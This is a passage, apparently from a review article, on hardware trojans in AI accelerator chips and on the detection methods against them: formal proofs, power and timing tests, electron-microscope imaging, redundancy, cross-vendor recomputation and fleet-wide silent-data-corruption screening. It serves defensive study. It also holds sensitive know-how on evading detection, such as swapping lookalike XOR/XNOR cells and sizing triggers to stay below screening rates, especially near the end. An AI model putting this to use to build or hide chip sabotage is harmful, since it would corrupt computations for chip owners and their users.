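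Engineers can instead try to prove a property of the RTL, for example that the multiplier's output always equals the product of its inputs. A common method, bounded model checking, copies the circuit's logic once for each clock cycle and uses a solver to check whether the property can fail within, say, 1,000 cycles. A Trojan that waits for a 36-bit counter to fill up would activate after 69 seconds on a chip running at a billion cycles per second, but the solver would need 69 billion copies of the logic to reach that point. The single-image simulation in the FINN case had the same weakness on a much smaller scale.

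An unbounded proof uses induction to cover any number of cycles. The solver assumes that the property holds in one cycle and tries to prove that it holds in the next. It can start from any combination of register values, including a counter one step short of its target, so the proof can fail immediately even if the trojan's countdown would take a century.

The drawback is false alarms, because many combinations of register values never occur in normal operation and the property may fail in some of them even on a clean chip. Engineers then add rules that exclude these states, but a rule that assumes an unfamiliar register always holds 0 could exclude the trojan's trigger by mistake.

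### Formal detection on neural network hardware

Chen and colleagues tested formal methods on their 2021 trojans, which send the wrong pixels or weights to a circuit that reads handwritten digits. The trigger combines a particular input sequence with a delay of a preset number of cycles. Seven days of simulation with randomly chosen images did not set it off. The trojans increased the circuit's area by only 0.4% on average.

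Four of the trojans replace operands, and a fifth copies the network's secret weights to an output. Accuracy stays at 99.64% with this fifth trojan, so checking the network's answers would not reveal it even if a test triggered it.

They then used JasperGold, a commercial verification program, to check two properties:

- Data can reach the convolution circuit only by way of memory. The trojans that replace operands violate this because they add a path around the memory.
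- Weights and offsets can leave memory for the chip's outputs only through the convolution circuit. The trojan that leaks the weights violates this.

JasperGold found all five trojans, taking 0.3 seconds on average, and displayed the illegal path for each. It searched all possible behaviour of the circuit for such a path, so no one had to guess the trigger sequence.

The result is encouraging but narrow. The network had only two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the same people wrote the properties and designed the trojans. A trojan inside a multiplier could satisfy both properties, since the multiplier would still receive the right operands from memory and send its result along the normal path. Chen and colleagues also recommend checking every calculation against the specification, which could catch such a trojan, but all the detections they report come from the path properties.

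The follow-up paper *Empirical study on security verification and assessment of neural network accelerator* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents six trojans with an overhead below 1.5%. Most either achieve their intended effect more than 98% of the time or leak data without disturbing the chip's function. The leaked data is encoded in the normal output to hide it better. The paper also discusses formal detection again and proposes a way to prioritize checks.

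Setting priorities is useful because writing properties takes much skilled work. Language models can help. Hasan and colleagues used one in an automated workflow to list the assets of a module in Nvidia's open NVDLA design, describe possible attacks and write the tests. That module only handles configuration commands, so the study gives no evidence about the design's multipliers.

### The buyer has no reference

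A company that buys AI chips usually can't run any of these proofs, because it has neither the RTL nor the netlist. It can still test the chips, but it often doesn't know exactly what the correct answer should be. Nvidia's documentation, as Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, quote it, states that "The accumulation order, rounding, and handling of subnormal inputs is unspecified." (Subnormal numbers are extremely small ones close to zero.)

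Researchers therefore work out the rules by experiment. They choose inputs for which different designs would give different answers, run them on the chip, and build a software model that gives the same results. Khattak and Mikaitis did this for eleven Nvidia GPUs. The rules change between generations:

| GPU | 16-bit inputs: products added at once | 16-bit inputs: fraction bits kept | 8-bit inputs: products added at once | 8-bit inputs: fraction bits kept |
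|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | – | – |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | – | – |
| H100 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 13 |
| B200 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

Some of this behaviour looks like a malfunction. On the V100, Khattak and Mikaitis added 2⁻²³ twice to a product of 2.25. The result was 2.25 + 2⁻²² when they formed the product as 1.5 × 1.5, but when they formed it as 1 × 2.25 the result was 2.25, which omits both small numbers.

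The cause is harmless. The tensor core lines up all the numbers by the largest exponent, and it calculates the exponent of a product by adding the exponents of the two operands. Both operands in 1.5 × 1.5 have exponent 0, while 2.25 has exponent 1. With 2.25, the chip therefore shifts the small numbers one place further, and they are lost. The chip thus gives two answers to what should be the same sum, and someone who didn't know this rule could easily suspect a fault or a trojan.

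Even specialists have disagreed about the rounding rules. An earlier study concluded that Nvidia's tensor cores round towards zero, but Valpey and colleagues found that they cut off the excess bits before adding. For 1 − 2⁻³⁰, rounding the exact answer towards zero gives the largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1, whereas a tensor core that first cuts off the small term gives exactly 1.

AMD doesn't document these details either. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) found that AMD's MI100 adds small groups of 16-bit products exactly and rounds only the final sum. An earlier study had reported that the same chip kept three extra bits.

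The software that divides a large matrix product into small ones is another source of uncertainty. On Nvidia GPUs, this is often the closed library cuBLAS. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) worked out the order in which cuBLAS adds numbers and wrote an open version that matched it bit for bit on three GPU types, except in cases affected by a bug they found in cuBLAS.

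These differences can affect a model's answers. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the batch size and the number and generation of GPUs. A trojan that lowered accuracy by one or two points could easily go unnoticed among differences that large. Some developers now remove part of this variation. DeepSeek, for instance, replaced cuBLAS with its own library so that training its V4 model would give the same bits every time.

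Buyers can compare a chip with the new software models, but these models are imperfect golden references. Khattak and Mikaitis checked theirs on up to 10 million random inputs per setting. Each input contains 16 products, so the checks covered up to 160 million operand pairs per setting. If the operands were uniformly random, that many pairs would have about a 4% chance of triggering a trojan that reacts to one particular pair of 16-bit numbers.

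A non-malicious example shows how rare behaviour can escape such tests. A user reported on GitHub that an Nvidia GPU and the published model gave different results for some inputs. The researchers traced the difference to an undocumented rule that applies only when all the products are extremely small, and added it to the model.

The researchers had good reason to treat the rule as part of the design, because it appeared on several GPU types. But if every chip of one type contained the same trojan, researchers who happened to trigger it might mistake it for an undocumented feature and copy it into the reference.

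## What can find or contain a trojan in a finished chip?

A trojan takes up space on the silicon, uses a little power and slows the wires connected to it, even when no test triggers it. An owner can look for these effects in a finished chip. If the search costs too much or finds nothing, the owner can still check some of the chip's results while it runs, which limits the harm a hidden trojan can do.

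### Power and timing

Measuring power is the cheapest method and leaves the chip intact. The tester runs the same inputs on a suspect chip and on trusted ones, then compares the readings.

Suppose clean chips use 100 watts on average, with a standard deviation of 5 watts from manufacturing variation, and a trojan adds half a watt. Each reading also has a random error of 1 watt. Averaging 10,000 readings shrinks this error to 0.01 watts but does not reduce the variation between chips. If the tester rejects every chip above 111.6 watts, a limit that 1% of clean chips exceed, the test will catch only 1.3% of chips with the trojan.

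The FINN trojans changed the estimated power by similarly small percentages. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the trojans would be hard to detect with ordinary power profiling, but didn't test a detector.

Comparing parts of the same chip avoids some of the variation between chips. A trojan that adds 10 milliwatts to a 100-watt chip changes the total by 0.01%. If the tester can switch off everything except the block containing the trojan, and that block uses 1 watt, the same trojan changes the reading by 1%. In a multiplier array, the tester could feed the same operands to one column after another and look for a column that uses more power than the rest. This comparison wouldn't reveal a trojan that an attacker copied into every column.

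A tester can also compare a chip's behaviour at different times. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes a method that records a chip's electromagnetic emissions and searches them for rare, brief changes. It needs no trusted chip, netlist or layout, but the trojan has to fire during the recording, and one with a 56-bit counter might not fire for two years.

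Normal changes in the data also affect the readings. In *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, Meyers (2026) used voltage fluctuations on the chip to reconstruct the images and sounds that a network was processing. A tester looking for a small trojan would therefore have to use the same inputs in every recording.

Voltage sensors built into a chip can continue to monitor it after it goes into service. *A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators* (2023) used such sensors on FPGAs to recognise attacks on the AI model with 94.0% accuracy, but it did not try to detect trojan circuits. Even an accurate detector can raise many false alarms on a busy chip. The FINN accelerator for CIFAR-10 processes about 2,000 images a second, so a detector that wrongly flagged 6% of normal runs would raise about 120 false alarms every second.

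*Concurrent Fault Detection for Binary Neural Network Accelerators via On-Chip Voltage Monitoring* (Meyers, Roodsari and Tahoori) uses voltage readings to detect hardware faults, including logic faults that conventional methods often miss. A trojan's active payload resembles a logic fault, so the same sensors might detect it. But a foundry that can tamper with a multiplier can also alter the sensors, and anyone who gains access to the readings may be able to reconstruct private inputs.

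Timing tests work in a similar way. The tester raises the clock speed until the results become wrong, then compares this limit with that of trusted chips. The test should expose a trojan that delays one of the chip's slowest paths. It won't expose a trojan on a wire with time to spare. It also won't expose the slowed multiplier of Ghandali and colleagues, which is late only for operands the tester is very unlikely to try.

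Repeating the speed test every year could help detect Heidary and Joardar's rewired adders. In their simulations, the tampered paths slowed faster than normal ageing would explain, so an owner might see the timing margin shrink before any errors appeared.

### Imaging the silicon

A microscope can reveal a trojan even if it never activates. The best public evidence comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023), which examined four chips from successive manufacturing generations. One team introduced ten differences, at random places, between each chip and its layout file, and another team tried to find them. In this scenario, the layout is clean and someone tampered with the chip during manufacture or transport.

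The search had four steps:

1. The team milled the chip open from the back and etched away the silicon to expose the lowest layer, where the logic cells are. (A cell is a ready-made gate or other small circuit from the manufacturer's library.)
2. A scanning electron microscope photographed this layer in tiles, and software joined them into one image.
3. The software lined up the image with the layout file and cut out a picture of each cell.
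4. Where the layout had only filler, the software looked for vias, the small metal contacts that working logic needs. Where the layout had a logic cell, it compared the picture with a reference cell of the same type.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
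| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Software time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for an analyst to check the pictures by eye. Dust or debris affected 161 cells.

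A data-centre chip is far larger. At the speed of the 28-nanometre scan, one microscope would need about 3.4 years to image a chip of 800 square millimetres. Newer chips also need finer images because their features are smaller. At 2 microseconds per pixel, with pixels 1 nanometre wide, the same area would take about 51 years. Using several microscopes or imaging only part of the chip could shorten the work.

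The process also destroys the chip, so the owner can never inspect the ones that go into service. Imaging one chip is enough if the foundry has tampered with all of them, but if it has tampered with one in a hundred, the inspector must destroy 299 for a 95% chance of including a tampered one. To add or replace cells, the foundry must alter the masks, the stencils that print the circuit, so such a change would probably be in every chip made with those masks.

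X-ray and infrared imaging leave the chip intact, but X-ray imaging at this level of detail needs a particle accelerator, and infrared imaging has limited resolution.

### What this means for a multiplier array

A multiplier array should be easier to inspect than most circuits. If the designers laid out one processing element and copied it 65,536 times, an inspector can compare each copy with its neighbours. A single odd copy should stand out, even without the layout file, which a chip buyer rarely has. Dust is also less of a problem, because it is unlikely to land on the same spot in many copies.

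If all the copies contain the same trojan, they will match. The inspector could average their images into one very clear picture, but would need the layout to find the trojan. Comparing the copies with each other is also harder if the layout software arranged each element's gates separately, because even clean elements would look different. The inspector would then have to compare individual gates, as Puschner and colleagues did.

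### Cells that look alike

All three missed changes were on the 28-nanometre chip. Puschner and colleagues suggested fixing this with better images or better software. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) returned to the same images to find out whether the microscope or the cells had caused the misses.

They combined pictures of up to 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise, then recorded only the positions of the vias. For each pair of equally wide cells with different functions, they calculated the share of vias that didn't match, so a score of 0 means the patterns are identical. The average was between 0.62 and 0.65 for the three older cell libraries but only 0.5 for the 28-nanometre library, which had five pairs with a score of 0. The 90-nanometre and 40-nanometre libraries had one such pair each.

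The cells themselves were therefore a large part of the problem, because better images can't separate two cells by their vias if the vias are in the same places. Most of the lookalikes give opposite outputs for the same inputs, as XOR and XNOR gates do.

Dorschel and colleagues used a new method to find all the changes from the 2023 trial, with fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. However, the changes in that trial were chosen at random, and a careful attacker would choose lookalike cells. Dorschel and colleagues swapped three lookalike cells in the layout of a 65-nanometre version of a small processor, and two in a 28-nanometre version. Either set of swaps would let any program run with full privileges. They checked the designs in simulation and did not manufacture them.

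Adders contain many XOR gates, so a multiplier has many places for such a swap. But replacing an XOR with an XNOR inverts the adder's sum bit every time. If that bit is worth 16 in the final result, 19 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 19. An ordinary factory test would detect this immediately. To hide the change, the attacker would need a trigger, which Dorschel and colleagues expect would take considerably more replaced cells.

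Designers can prevent these swaps by not using the lookalike cells. Excluding all nine cell types in the five 28-nanometre pairs increased the processor's area by 0.013% and its power by 0.022%. A foundry could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

Rewired inputs are harder to see than most replaced cells because images of the lowest layer show which cells are present but not how the wires above connect them. An inspector would probably have to image the wiring layers and trace individual wires to find Heidary and Joardar's adders. Comparing neighbouring multipliers wouldn't help if the attacker had rewired every multiplier the same way.

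An electron microscope can also reveal altered dopants, as Sugawara and colleagues showed. However, Dorschel and colleagues expect that doing this evenly across a whole chip would be extremely costly. It would take more preparation and microscope time, and would probably require destroying more chips.

### Duplicating the most vulnerable parts

Redundancy can keep a chip working even if every inspection has missed the trojan. Sun and colleagues found that the processing elements for ReLU6, max pooling and the final classification were the most vulnerable in their traffic-sign classifiers, and designed two defences for them.

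The first builds three copies of each protected element and takes a majority vote. If one copy gives a wrong result, the other two outvote it immediately.

The second checks the elements in turn, one per clock tick, by giving the same inputs to two checking elements. If the element being checked disagrees with the majority of the three, a spare replaces it. A full round takes 52 to 148 clock ticks, depending on the network, which is at most about 1.5 microseconds at 100 million ticks a second.

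| | Majority vote | Checks in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Extra area | 6–10% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Recovery | Immediate | Up to 148 clock ticks |
| Images misclassified under attack | 9–14% | 5–14% |

For comparison, the worst attack on the unprotected networks raised the last figure from 4–9% (without a trojan) to 100%. The area figures are for an FPGA and could differ on a custom chip.

The lower-overhead defence did as well as the voting version or better because it also covered the pooling elements at the edge of the image. The voting version left these out to save area, and Sun and colleagues assumed the attacker would target these unprotected elements.

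Both defences depend on strong assumptions about where the trojan is. Sun and colleagues assume that someone added a single trojan to one element while assembling the design or manufacturing the chip. If the attacker had altered the element's original design, all three copies would contain the trojan and could vote for the same wrong result.

Neither defence protects the multipliers. The overhead is low largely because the protected elements are tiny by comparison. Sun and colleagues left the multipliers out because the very mild trojans they designed did little harm there. These defences would not correct a stronger trojan there, such as one that flipped a high bit in a product.

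The second defence also works best against a trojan that stays on. In the largest design, it checks 144 ReLU6 elements in turn. If one of them gave a wrong result for a single tick, the defence would have only about a 1 in 144 chance of checking it at that moment.

A checksum can cover the matrix products that these defences leave out. In the first worked example, adding the two input rows gives (4, 6), and multiplying this by the weights gives (62, 0), which matches the output's column totals, 19 + 43 and 2 − 2. The check relies on matrix multiplication being linear, so it doesn't directly cover nonlinear functions such as ReLU, softmax and normalization.

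### Recomputing on another maker's chip

An owner can check the multipliers and the nonlinearity units together by repeating some of the work on another company's chip. Two independent designs are unlikely to contain the same trojan with the same trigger, so an input that makes one chip fail should leave the other unaffected. The owner doesn't need the layout or a chip known to be clean. Sums of int8 products should match exactly, because whole numbers give the same total in any order. Floating-point results usually differ slightly, since each maker has its own, partly undocumented, rounding rules, so the owner has to accept small differences. If the owner accepts differences of up to 0.05 in each logit, a trojan that stays within this limit can change the answer only when the top two logits are within 0.1 of each other. It could not change the answer in the earlier example, where "cat" led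 "dog" by 1.2.

In a language model's output, one different word can change everything that follows. The owner can avoid this by giving both chips the same preceding text at every step and comparing their logits rather than their finished answers.

Repeating all the work would roughly double the computing, so most owners would check only a sample. If they rechecked a random 1% of requests and a trojan had corrupted 100 requests, they would have a 63% chance of rechecking at least one corrupted request. If the trojan had corrupted only one request, the chance would be 1%.

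Two makers may also use the same foundry. TSMC in Taiwan, for example, manufactures AI chips for both Nvidia and AMD. To defeat the comparison, a dishonest foundry would have to put a trojan in each design and make both trojans produce nearly the same wrong result for the same input.

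## What do undetected arithmetic errors in data centres show?

Ordinary hardware defects show how long wrong arithmetic can go unnoticed outside the laboratory. If a defective chip can give wrong results for months before its owner notices, a trojan that causes similar errors could probably go undetected for at least as long, because, unlike a defect, it is designed to hide. Since 2021, several companies that run very large data centres have published what they know about these defective chips.

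### Processors that pass their tests

*Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) describes processor cores at Google that had passed the manufacturer's tests and otherwise ran normally, but occasionally gave wrong results, often with no other symptom. Google's engineers called these cores "mercurial". Most software is not designed to handle them, because it is written on the assumption that a processor either works correctly or stops. A small change to a program could make the errors much more or less frequent, because a defect might affect only one component of the core.

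Meta reported the same problem that year. One of its databases lost files because a machine sometimes calculated a file's size as zero. Engineers traced the error to a single core, which returned 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ but correctly returned 142 for 1.1⁵².

Neither Google nor Meta published an exact rate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, quote Google's estimate as a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines, and Meta's as hundreds of processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. Their own study covered more than a million processors at Alibaba over 32 months and found 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000.

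| Time of the test | Faulty processors found per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| After delivery from the factory | 0.776 |
| After delivery to the data centre | 0.180 |
| After installing a new system, before use | 2.306 |
| During use | 0.348 |

Alibaba caught 90% of these faulty processors before putting them to work. But most of those were caught only in the third round of tests, so either the first two rounds had missed the fault or it had developed between rounds.

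Wang and colleagues examined 27 of the faulty processors closely. In 19 the defect affected calculations, and in the other eight it affected how cores share data. One processor gave wrong results for an instruction that multiplies and adds in a single step, as a MAC does. In two others, the faulty instruction was probably one that computes arctangents.

The errors in floating-point numbers were usually small because they mostly affected the mantissa. In 64-bit floating-point numbers, 99.9% of the errors changed the result by less than 0.02%. Errors in 32-bit integers were much larger, and 40% of them changed the result by more than 100%. A neural network would probably work normally despite nearly all the 64-bit floating-point errors, so its owner would be unlikely to notice a core that made only those.

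Heat made many of the faults worse. In six of the 27 processors, the error rate rose exponentially with temperature. One test on one processor, which idled at about 45 °C, failed only above 59 °C. Engineers ran that test for several days at lower temperatures and saw no errors. Another core failed only when neighbouring cores were busy, because they warmed it.

Running the faulty instruction didn't always produce an error either. On one processor, seven test programs used a defective instruction, but only two produced errors. In a group of tens of thousands of processors, 560 of the 633 test programs found no errors. These defects behave rather like trojans with a trigger, although nobody chose the condition that sets them off.

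### Screening a fleet

*Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022) compares two kinds of screening that Meta uses. Fleetscanner runs longer tests on machines that are out of service, for example during maintenance. Ripple runs very short tests alongside normal work. According to Data Center Knowledge, the short tests find 70% of the faults in Meta's fleet within 15 days, but only the longer tests find the rest, and each machine gets those about once every six months. One of those remaining faults could therefore corrupt results for about six months if it appeared just after a long test.

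Some faults don't show up under testing even when engineers know which machine to test. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes crashes in a database service behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's engineers first ruled out a hardware fault because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. They then used a script to sort a year of crash records and found two unrelated problems, an 18-year-old software bug and a single physical machine whose processor miscalculated without raising an alarm. Several weeks of stress testing failed to reproduce the processor fault, but the crashes linked to that machine stopped when the engineers removed it.

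### The same problem in GPUs

AI accelerators have the same problem. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, Google, 2025) reports that defective chips of every type used for computing in data centres escape factory tests at ten or more times the industry's target rate. ZenML's summary of Meta's work gives a rate of about one fault per thousand modern accelerators. Cosmic rays, the older worry, cause errors in about one device in a million.

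These rates count faulty chips and don't measure how much damage the chips do. An Nvidia talk announced by @Scale described the effect of such errors on the training and use of large language models as "poorly understood". *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faulty gates in a commercial-class GPU for more than three million simulator hours. Single-bit flips were a minority of the resulting bit-flip errors, and other faults produced zeros, infinities or "not a number" codes. Many fault-injection experiments flip one bit at a time, so they may be a poor model of a defective GPU.

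The most detailed evidence comes from *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 defective GPUs from the training clusters of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Tests before deployment had caught only a quarter of the faults. Another quarter appeared within two months of use, and 40% appeared after about a year. The GPU vendor's explanation is that heavy computing gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. If so, even a perfect test on delivery would have missed most of the faults.

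The faults also depended on the number format. Zheng and colleagues ran matrix multiplications in six formats on four of the GPUs. All four gave correct results in the two 16-bit formats, the most common in training, but wrong results in at least one other. On another test, one GPU's errors averaged less than 0.001. The error counters, clock speeds and temperatures of the defective GPUs looked the same as those of healthy ones.

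In one case, engineers restarted a training job ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped at different steps in six of the runs and stayed normal in the others. A software bug would usually cause a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware. Teams often spend days or weeks looking for bugs in correct code before they suspect the hardware.

In a comparison on GPUs known to be faulty, the usual hardware diagnostics found only 30% of them, and a popular stress test found 20%. Some of the GPUs gave a wrong result in every repeat of the calculation that had exposed them, while others did so in only one repeat in 100 million. To have a 95% chance of catching a GPU that fails this rarely, a tester would need about 300 million repeats and would also have to know which calculation to repeat. On two GPUs, adding monitoring code changed the timing enough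 to reduce the error rate, making the faults harder to detect.

### What large training runs recorded

Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs for 54 days. According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Altenbernd and colleagues report that silent data corruption caused six of them. Meta doesn't seem to have explained publicly how it diagnosed these six.

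Google reported that silent corruption affected the training of its first Gemini models every week or two. Its engineers found the faulty chips with deterministic replay, which repeats the same work and checks whether the result differs. By the time of Gemini 2.5, the software automatically repeated any training step whose numbers looked suspicious. Google reported in 2025 that the software repeated about 0.25% of that model's training steps and that 6% of the repeats revealed hardware errors, which is roughly one corrupted step in 6,700.

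These methods start from something that looks wrong. A second ByteDance team, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, checked calculations continuously whether or not anything looked wrong. Their system, Aegis, uses two checks:

- For some matrix products, it uses a checksum like the one described earlier, but with row totals instead of column totals. If the totals differ by more than rounding would explain, the system repeats part of the calculation later and compares the two results bit for bit.
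- Training software often computes the same intermediate values twice, because recomputing them takes less memory than storing them. Aegis compares a short fingerprint of the two results.

Aegis found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training and slowed the jobs by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure, so the other 15 would probably have gone unnoticed without Aegis's checks.

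| Training | Chips | Duration | Silent corruption found | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 54 days | 6 interruptions | Not published |
| First Gemini models | Not published | Not published | One event every 1–2 weeks | Deterministic replay |
| ByteDance (Zheng and colleagues) | Not published | Not published | 40 defective GPUs | Replay after a visible problem |
| ByteDance (Lei and colleagues) | About 10,000 in one job | 35 million GPU-hours | 18 incidents | Continuous checks |

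The rates are fairly consistent. Aegis found one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, so a job with 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days, close to Google's figure. The Llama 3 run had one recorded incident per 3.5 million GPU-hours, but that counts only corruption that interrupted the job. If five in six incidents stayed invisible there too, about 30 more would have gone unrecorded. This is a rough guess, because the two companies used different clusters and looked for faults in different ways.

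Lei and colleagues also tried the vendor's diagnostic tests on eight machines with known faults. The tests took hours and detected two of the eight. All eight had passed ByteDance's own stress tests before going into service, so their faults were hard to detect. Aegis detected all eight, although each of its checks missed some.

In one of the eight, the fault was in the kind of circuit that an arithmetic trojan would target. A matrix product with 768 rows and 2,048 columns had errors only at regular positions, mostly in runs of four neighbouring numbers. The team looked up which part of the GPU had computed those positions and traced every error to the same execution unit. The unit's matrix circuit gave wrong answers, while its ordinary vector circuit handled the same inputs correctly. Engineers can therefore trace wrong arithmetic to one small part of a GPU without opening the chip, if they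 know the correct results.

Experiments by Ma and colleagues suggest why so few incidents showed up in the training results: faulty machines can change a model's weights without visibly changing its loss curve. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues give a similar reason for comparing training runs bit by bit. A loss value summarises millions of operations, so one wrong operation barely changes it.

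### An error shared by many servers

A trojan present in every chip has no close parallel among manufacturing faults. A software error that reaches many servers is a better comparison. Anthropic described one in September 2025, in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, after users had complained for weeks about worse answers from its Claude models. Two of the three issues were a routing mistake and a faulty server setting. The third began with number formats on Google's Tensor Processing Units:

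1. Claude computed the probabilities of the next token in bfloat16. The chip's vector circuits work in 32 bits, so the compiler moved some of the steps to 32 bits for speed and left others in bfloat16.
2. Steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could now disagree, and that token sometimes dropped out. Suppose its probability is 0.2515, which bfloat16 rounds to 0.2520. If one step sets the cut-off at 0.2520 and another compares the unrounded 0.2515 with it, the best token fails the test.
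3. Engineers noticed a version of this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround.
4. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround. It had been hiding a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes and model settings, this method returned completely wrong results.

Anthropic withdrew the change from Claude Haiku 3.5 after about ten days and from Claude Opus 3 after about two and a half weeks. It then switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens.

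Anthropic's evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The bug was also hard to reproduce, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. The other two issues caused different symptoms on different hardware at the same time, so users' complaints seemed to follow no pattern. The complaints still exposed the problem, because they kept coming while the benchmarks looked normal.

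The chips in this case worked as designed. Two servers running the same faulty program on the same inputs could have produced the same wrong answer, so comparing them might not have revealed the error. The error lasted for weeks even though Anthropic was actively looking for the cause. But it was frequent enough for users to notice, and Anthropic could undo it with a software update. A trojan that affected one answer in ten million would probably not cause so many complaints, and the chip's owner couldn't remove it from the silicon.

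### From honest faults to trojans

Errors found in data centres are fairly strong evidence that a chip can pass its factory tests and its owner's stress tests, yet give wrong results for months without leaving a trace in any log. Engineers who notice wrong results also tend to blame software first.

An owner who traced an error to a chip might still fail to recognise a trojan. Alibaba sent most of its hundreds of faulty processors back to the manufacturer. Returning a defective chip makes sense, but if the manufacturer had tampered with it, the owner would be giving the evidence to the attacker.

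But nearly all these faults were found because one chip differed from its neighbours. OpenAI's crashes came from one machine in one region. Zheng and colleagues give two halves of a cluster the same data and look for a mismatch. They acknowledge that this fails if every copy makes the same error at once, but consider that unlikely because real defects are rare and independent. If it does happen, they fall back on machines known to be good and the vendor's diagnostics. If every chip contained the same trojan, there would be no good machines to use.

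The checks in Aegis depend less on healthy neighbours, so they are more promising against a trojan in every chip. How well they would work depends on the trigger:

- A trojan with a counter might corrupt a value the first time the chip computes it and leave the second computation alone. The fingerprints would then differ, even if every GPU in the cluster had the same trojan.
- A trojan that reacts to particular operands would probably corrupt both computations in the same way, and the fingerprints would match. The row totals could still reveal the error. But Aegis confirms a suspicion by repeating the calculation, and a tampered chip might repeat the same wrong result, which the system would put down to rounding.

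Aegis partly guards against the second problem. It compares the size of each difference with those on other GPUs, which are processing different data, and raises a warning if one is about a million times larger than normal. This should expose a payload that flips a high exponent bit, but not one whose errors stay close to normal rounding error. No one seems to have tested any of these systems against a trojan.

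Accidental faults also tend to recur. In about half the combinations of processor and test that failed at Alibaba, errors occurred more than once a minute. Every incident that Aegis confirmed could be reproduced on the same GPU, though this took anywhere from seconds to days. A tester can make the errors appear sooner by heating the chip and keeping it busy. This might also expose a trojan made from slowed transistors, but it would not hasten a digital trigger such as a 64-bit operand match or a particular date. The success of stress tests against some defects is therefore little evidence that they would find a trojan with such a trigger.

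An owner can also compare chips from two vendors. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta has trained tens of models on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and that the training losses agreed to within 0.3%. In the simulations by Altenbernd and colleagues, faults raised the final loss by 2.5% to 3.7%. An increase that large on only one vendor's chips would have been visible in Meta's comparison. The comparison can't rule out a smaller effect, or a trojan that had not yet activated.

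Fleet screening also limits how often a trojan can fire without arousing suspicion. If every chip in a 10,000-GPU job contained a trojan that fired once a year, the job would have about 27 corrupted calculations a day, compared with one incident every eight days from ordinary defects. If the errors were large enough for the checks to detect, engineers would soon suspect another cause. To stay at or below the rate that Aegis recorded, each trojan could fire no more than about once in 220 years.

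At a billion operations a second with uniformly random operands, a trigger in one multiplier would have to compare about 63 bits to be that rare. If the chip had 65,536 tampered multipliers, each trigger would have to compare about 79. Comparing the extra bits takes few gates, so an attacker could easily meet this limit with a well-chosen digital trigger. The limit is much harder to meet with simpler designs, such as a payload that is always on, a trigger that matches a single pair of 16-bit operands, or an adder that starts to fail as it ages.
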